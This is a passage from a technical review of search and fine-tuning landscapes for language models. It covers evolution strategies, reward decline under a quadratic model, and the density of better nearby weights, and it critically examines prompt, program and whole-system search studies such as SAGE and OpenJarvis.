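To test the idea, Liang and colleagues measured the average gain from the best of N perturbations. The gain flattened beyond about 30 to 40 perturbations for every model size and task. Larger models did not need more perturbations, which is the useful finding. The flattening alone proves little, as they acknowledge, because the best of N draws improves more and more slowly for most distributions. For normally distributed scores, it rises from 2.0 standard deviations above the mean at N = 30 to only 2.25 at N = 50.

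The same hypothesis may explain why reward can fall during training. Liang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 100 GSM8K problems with fixed settings, and the reward on those problems rose quickly, peaked, and then fell. This happened with both ES and GRPO, though less cleanly with GRPO. Over-optimisation doesn't explain the fall, because in over-optimisation the proxy reward keeps rising. Overfitting doesn't explain it either, because the reward fell on the training problems themselves.

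Their explanation uses a landscape with a single peak and no other structure:

J = 1 − ½ · Σ λᵢxᵢ².

Here xᵢ is the distance from the peak in direction i and λᵢ is the curvature. Each update removes a fraction αλᵢ of the distance and adds random noise:

xᵢ ← (1 − αλᵢ) · xᵢ + α · (σ/√N) · ξ,

where ξ is a standard normal number. Steep directions lose their initial distance quickly. In flat directions the pull is weak, so noise builds up slowly and for a long time. It stops building when the average of xᵢ² due to noise reaches

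ασ² / (N · λᵢ · (2 − αλᵢ)).

Multiplying by λᵢ/2 gives the reward lost in that direction, which is about ασ²/(4N) for small steps. This loss barely depends on the curvature, so the loss in a flat direction eventually matches the loss in a steep one, and there are many more flat directions.

A worked example uses α = 0.1 and σ²/N = 0.2, with 16 steep directions of curvature 1 and 112 flat directions of curvature 0.05. At the start, the model has lost 1 point of reward in the steep directions and none in the flat ones.

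| Step | Average loss in steep directions | Average loss in flat directions | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 18 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 500 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.36 |

The average reward peaks at step 18 and then falls by more than half. With four times as many perturbations per step, it peaks at 0.94 around step 25 and settles at 0.84. If every direction had the same curvature, the reward would not peak and then decline. The decline also depends on the starting point, since a model that begins far from the best values in the flat directions can still improve along them.

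A restart from the original weights at step 500 would bring the reward back to 0.80 within 18 steps. This landscape has no local optima, although the recovery would look like an escape from one. Going back to the checkpoint from step 18 would work equally well without retraining. To keep the reward near its peak, Liang and colleagues suggest stopping early, reducing the noise over time or shrinking the steps.

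They did not measure the full curvature of a real model, and they note that training may also drift from one region to another, which the quadratic model leaves out. The account still fits the forgetting Abdi and colleagues observed, because drift along directions that are flat for Countdown could easily damage another skill.

### What density implies about ruggedness

If many nearby models are better, the starting model is not at a local optimum for that task, and almost any search will make progress at first. Gan and Isola draw this conclusion and present RandOpt as a probe rather than a superior method. A dense neighbourhood therefore gives little reason to prefer jumps or restarts to gradient steps. It also doesn't show that the landscape is smooth further away. RandOpt's gains levelled off with more guesses and with larger models, and Gan and Isola suggest that further progress may require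 leaving the neighbourhood, and that good solutions could again be rare in the regions outside it.

These measurements describe pretrained or instruction-tuned models before the new training began. Measuring the density around a policy that has already stopped improving would tell us more about stalling. It would take little compute to score about 300 perturbations of such a policy on a few hundred problems and retest the winners on new ones. A density of several percent would rule out a local optimum at that noise level. Finding no improvement would be weaker evidence, because the density could still be up to 1% or the noise could have been too large.

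Apart from the conciseness runs, the experiments scored models by their accuracy on benchmarks. With a learned reward model, solution density would also include perturbations that exploit the reward model's errors, and the experiments did not measure how common those are. Because RandOpt selects strongly, keeping the top 1% of 5,000 models, part of the selected models' lead would come from errors in the reward model. Voting could outweigh an exploit that only a few of them shared, but not one that most of them shared.

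The chemistry task is a small example of this. The model has to choose one of ten reaction classes, some much more common than others. Dufour and colleagues found that RandOpt raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's score to 24.9%, compared with 6.9% or less from ordinary voting. But the selected models named the most common class for 76% of the test reactions, and always naming that class would have scored 31.9%.

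## Searches over prompts, programs and training settings

Language models can also search over text, such as a prompt, a short program or a settings file. The model proposes a changed version, a fixed procedure scores it, and the search keeps or discards it. Researchers can record every candidate with its score and run several strategies on the same task, which makes it easier to map how scores vary than in a search over billions of weights.

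Most of these searches don't change the model's weights, so we can learn only a limited amount from them about fine-tuning. Text has no gradient, so the searches are more like hill climbing on bit strings than like GRPO. A rugged landscape over prompts or answers doesn't imply a rugged one over weights. Rejecting an edit also leaves the model unchanged, so these searches can't reduce its coverage the way repeated training can.

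### Graphs of programs

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search*, mapped searches in which a language model writes programs. The evolutionary method kept a population of 20 programs, used the model to write new ones based on them, and retained the better programs. Each run scored up to 2,000 programs.

The six tasks were packing items into bins, three route-planning problems, steering an underpowered car up a hill, and finding a formula for bacterial growth. The six models included GPT-3.5-Turbo and DeepSeek-V3. Programs have no natural distance between them, so Liu and colleagues counted two programs as neighbours if a model had written one from the other. In their graph, each program is a point, and a line connects each parent program to the program written from it, weighted by how often that step occurred.

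They judged ruggedness from plots of the scores and from how the scores were distributed. They did not report an autocorrelation, although scores of parents and children are what the one-step correlation needs. The landscapes looked quite different from task to task:

- **Packing and routing.** There were many peaks of similar height, and about 80% of programs scored in the best fifth of the range. Good programs were harder to reach when deliveries had time windows.
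- **The car.** Most programs failed, a few did very well, and almost none were in between.
- **Bacterial growth.** About 98% of formulas were far from the best one, since a small change to a formula can greatly change its fit.

These percentages depend on the search as much as on the landscape. A search that builds new programs from good ones will sample good regions more often, and a single terrible program can widen the range so much that nearly all the others fall in the best fifth of that range.

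Liu and colleagues also saw no *funnel*, meaning that the peaks did not get higher towards one central region. Theory suggests that without a funnel, kicks lose much of their advantage over fresh starts. Liu and colleagues recommend adding restarts or occasional long jumps to local search, but they tested neither.

On the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities), programs had an average of 2.2 to 4.8 connections, depending on the model. Liu and colleagues interpret few connections as broad exploration and many as local refinement. But if every program had exactly one parent, the average would be just under 2 on any landscape, so a sparse graph is weak evidence about the landscape. The comparison also leaves out the quality of the programs each model found.

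They varied the population size from 2 to 50 on the same problem. Small populations concentrated on a few regions, while large ones found more varied programs and produced family trees with more branches. They again compared the shapes of the searches rather than the final scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether a larger population finds a better program.

### Evolving prompts against random search

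In *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, Wang, Hu and Bing (2025) compared search strategies by their results. They started with a prompt containing worked examples and searched for tokens to delete. Each token is either kept or deleted, so a prompt with n tokens has 2^n versions, like a string of n bits. The best versions were often ungrammatical. Shortening one well-known instruction to "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer" raised InstructGPT's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 81.5% to 86.7%.

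Repeated runs of a greedy search that deleted prompt tokens in random order ended at different prompts with different accuracies. This suggests many local optima, but the search could not restore deleted tokens, so some runs may have ended at prompts that restoring a token would have improved.

They then generated 1,000 different prompts by random search and 1,000 by evolution for each of two tasks: recognising subjective sentences and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A prompt counted as a success if it beat the average result of their hill climber. Evolution succeeded far more often, and random search's relative success rate fell towards zero as the prompts got longer.

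The theory predicts this. Suppose a prompt works only if it keeps five particular tokens, and random pruning keeps each token half the time. Then one randomly pruned prompt in 32 works. If twenty tokens are necessary, only about one in a million does. Evolutionary search deletes one to four tokens at a time from a prompt that already works, so it keeps most of the necessary tokens.

The table shows accuracy in percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The threshold climber tries deleting each token in turn and keeps the deletion if accuracy stays above about 96% of the best so far. The steepest climber tests every possible deletion and makes the best one. A 1-shot prompt contains one worked example, and a 4-shot prompt contains four.

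| Prompt and task | Original | Threshold climber | Steepest climber | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-shot, subjective sentences | 66.7 | 74.5 | 77.3 | 86.5 |
| 1-shot, sentence inference | 61.9 | 68.6 | 68.4 | 69.2 |
| 1-shot, review ratings | 52.2 | 60.2 | 58.5 | 59.7 |
| 1-shot, average of six tasks | 69.6 | 74.8 | 75.3 | 77.5 |
| 4-shot, subjective sentences | 74.0 | 86.9 | not reported | 93.1 |
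| 4-shot, sentence inference | 60.0 | 67.3 | not reported | 78.6 |
| 4-shot, average of six tasks | 72.0 | 77.3 | not reported | 81.3 |

The steepest climber stopped after deleting only 8.7% of the tokens, which fits the theory that greedy climbs are short. The threshold climber deleted 60.2% because it accepted small losses, but its average accuracy was no higher. Hill climbing trailed evolution most on subjective sentences and, with longer prompts, on inference. It was slightly ahead on review ratings.

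Evolution also had a much larger budget in this table, up to 10,000 prompts for the 1-shot runs and 100,000 for the 4-shot ones. A climber with the same budget could have restarted many times, but the comparison doesn't show how well it would have done.

The population began as identical copies of the original prompt. Starting from randomly pruned copies instead brought no significant advantage. Wang and colleagues found it more important to let only new offspring compete for places in the population, which stopped the search from settling too early on one kind of prompt.

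Final accuracy on sentence inference still depended heavily on the original prompt. It ranged from 60.8% to 75.1% across three templates that differed only in details such as separators, spacing and minor wording. Deletion can only produce shorter versions of the original prompt, so a long search doesn't make up for a poor start.

Even this simple search could exploit its score, which came from a small set of examples. Wang and colleagues therefore re-ranked the top-scoring 5% or 10% of prompts by their accuracy on 200 validation examples. This is a small version of checking a policy against a separate measure of the true reward.

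### Does ruggedness predict the best strategy?

Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, measured the ruggedness of prompt landscapes directly. They converted each prompt into a vector that represents its meaning, then calculated a *semivariogram*, which is half the average squared difference in score between prompts a given distance apart. If V is the variance of the scores and ρ(d) their correlation at distance d, this equals

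γ(d) = V · (1 − ρ(d)).

The curve rises with distance and levels off once the scores are unrelated. For writing financial formulas and operating everyday apps, it levelled off at about a quarter of the distance it did for labelling financial terms, so the landscapes of the first two tasks are more rugged.

Zhu and colleagues ran three strategies on each task for ten rounds, with three new prompts per round. The first made varied rewrites of the current best prompt. The second, a genetic algorithm, kept the two best prompts and sometimes combined them. The third, SAGE, used agents that ran code to diagnose errors before editing. All three received information about the errors, and all kept the old prompt unless a new one scored higher. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

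| Task | Landscape | No search | Varied rewrites | Genetic algorithm | Diagnosed edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial formulas | Rugged | 67.5 | 85.5 | 85.5 | 86.5 |
| Operating apps | Rugged | 63.7 | 78.0 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Financial terms | Smooth | 70.7 | 77.5 | 76.2 | 76.5 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the best search method depends on the type of error as well as on ruggedness. In their view, diagnosis helps when one reasoning mistake leads to others, and simpler search is enough when the errors differ from task to task.

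The differences are too small to support either half of that explanation. The winning margin was two of 200 test problems for formulas, one of 168 tasks for apps, and about four of 441 examples for financial terms, averaged over three runs. Searching at all raised scores by 5.5 to 19 points, far more than the choice of strategy did. None of the strategies used restarts.

The same team also used SAGE for eight rounds on a mental-health chatbot, testing new prompts on real users. The fixed score was the share of users who returned the next day. Chaining the measured gains of the winning prompts gave a 29.4% improvement. Correcting for the luck that helped those prompts win reduced this to 13.2%, so selection had produced more than half of the apparent gain. The correction doesn't address whether returning users were healthier, which is closer to the true reward than the return rate is.

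### Restarting a search over a whole system

The most direct test of restarts comes from OpenJarvis, a personal assistant that runs on the user's own device. In *Personal AI, On Personal Devices*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2026) describe the assistant using a specification with editable fields for the language model, the software that runs the model, the agent's prompts and reasoning loop, and its tools and memory.

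A stronger cloud model, the *teacher*, reads records of failed tasks, groups them by cause and proposes an edit. The edit may change several fields at once. The search accepts it if the targeted group improves and no other group gets worse by more than 1%. The search stops after five sessions without progress or when the budget runs out.

An edit can also trigger fine-tuning, either with GRPO or with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights. Each fine-tuning run is then one step in a greedy search over specifications. Edits to the model, including its weights and settings, made up 16% to 44% of accepted edits, depending on the benchmark.

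Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested restarts by running the whole search several times and keeping the result with the highest validation score. The student model was Qwen3.5-9B and the teacher was Claude Opus 4.6. The first four columns give accuracy in percent. The last column is the median teacher fee of $15.60 per search multiplied by the number of searches.

| Search | PinchBench (agent tasks) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | LiveResearchBench | DeepResearchBench | Teacher fees |
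|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 100.0 | 83.0 | 91.0 | 92.5 | $16 |
| One search, stopping after ten sessions without progress | 100.0 | 83.9 | 91.5 | 92.8 | not reported |
| Best of three | 100.0 | 84.4 | 92.1 | 93.3 | $47 |
| Best of five | 100.0 | 85.1 | 92.6 | 93.6 | $78 |

Running five searches instead of one raised scores by 1.2 points on average, or 1.6 excluding PinchBench, where a single search already reached the maximum. The extra searches add about $62 in fees per benchmark and increase local computation roughly fivefold.

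A separate test measured how much the result depends on the random seed. Across three seeds, the standard deviation ranged from 0 to 2.3 points for different teachers and benchmarks, with an average of 1.4. On LiveCodeBench with the same teacher, it was 1.8. The best of five normally distributed results is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 1.8, that is 2.1 points, the same as the gain from five searches. The restarts therefore did about as well as picking the luckiest of five similar runs, with no sign that one had found a much higher peak.

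Five runs could still miss a peak that few searches reach, especially as they all shared a starting specification and a teacher.

The LiveResearchBench results need extra caution. The average score in the seed test is 85.3% with Claude Opus 4.6 as teacher, but a single search in the restart test scores 91.0%. The paper reports 91% elsewhere with GPT 5.4 as teacher.

Larger edits gained much more than restarts. With the same budget, the teacher-guided search beat an evolutionary search by an average of 10.0 points over the four benchmarks, and beat a search that drew edits at random by 14.0. The evolutionary search kept a population and could merge two candidates, but each mutation changed only one field. The guided search differed in both respects, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its lead came from compound edits.

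A further test kept the teacher but limited it to one type of edit. The best single type reached 97.0% on PinchBench, 69.2% on LiveCodeBench and 79.0% on LiveResearchBench. By the table's figures, allowing all types added 3.0, 13.8 and 12.0 points, but the paper's text gives a range of 5.5 to 16.5. This is better evidence for a wider choice of edits, although it still doesn't separate the effect of changing several fields at once from that of changing them one after another.

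Changing the reward helped about as much as restarting. By default, fine-tuning rewarded accuracy and penalised energy use, delay and cost. Rewarding accuracy alone raised the LiveCodeBench result from 83.0% to 85.4%, slightly above what five searches achieved with the default reward.

### Where the theory fits and where it doesn't

None of these experiments shows that restarts, populations or larger edits help more when the landscape is more rugged. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested restarts without measuring ruggedness, which Zhu and colleagues measured in experiments that did not test restarts. On the two tasks that Zhu and colleagues found to be rugged, the genetic algorithm tied with varied rewrites on one and beat them by 1.8 points on the other. When Wang and colleagues pruned prompts, evolution ranged from 12 points ahead of the threshold climber to slightly behind it, but they did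 not measure whether its lead grew with ruggedness.

The theory fits best when a search chooses its changes blindly. As good prompts became rarer, random pruning became very unlikely to find one, and making small changes to a good prompt worked much better than drawing new prompts. The record law doesn't apply to OpenJarvis's compound edits, because the teacher chose them after reading the failures.

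Whether a point is a local optimum also depends on which edits the search can make. Suppose a new tool description lowers accuracy by 1 point on its own and a new prompt lowers it by 2, but together they raise it by 5. A greedy search that changes one field at a time is stuck, while one that can change both at once can gain the 5 points in a single step. Saad-Falcon and colleagues likewise say that the proposer defines the neighbourhood. A map of program families or of distances between prompts may therefore appear to have many local optima even when a good editor can easily escape them.

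The gain from compound edits is no argument for adding large random jumps to gradient training, where every update already changes many weights together.
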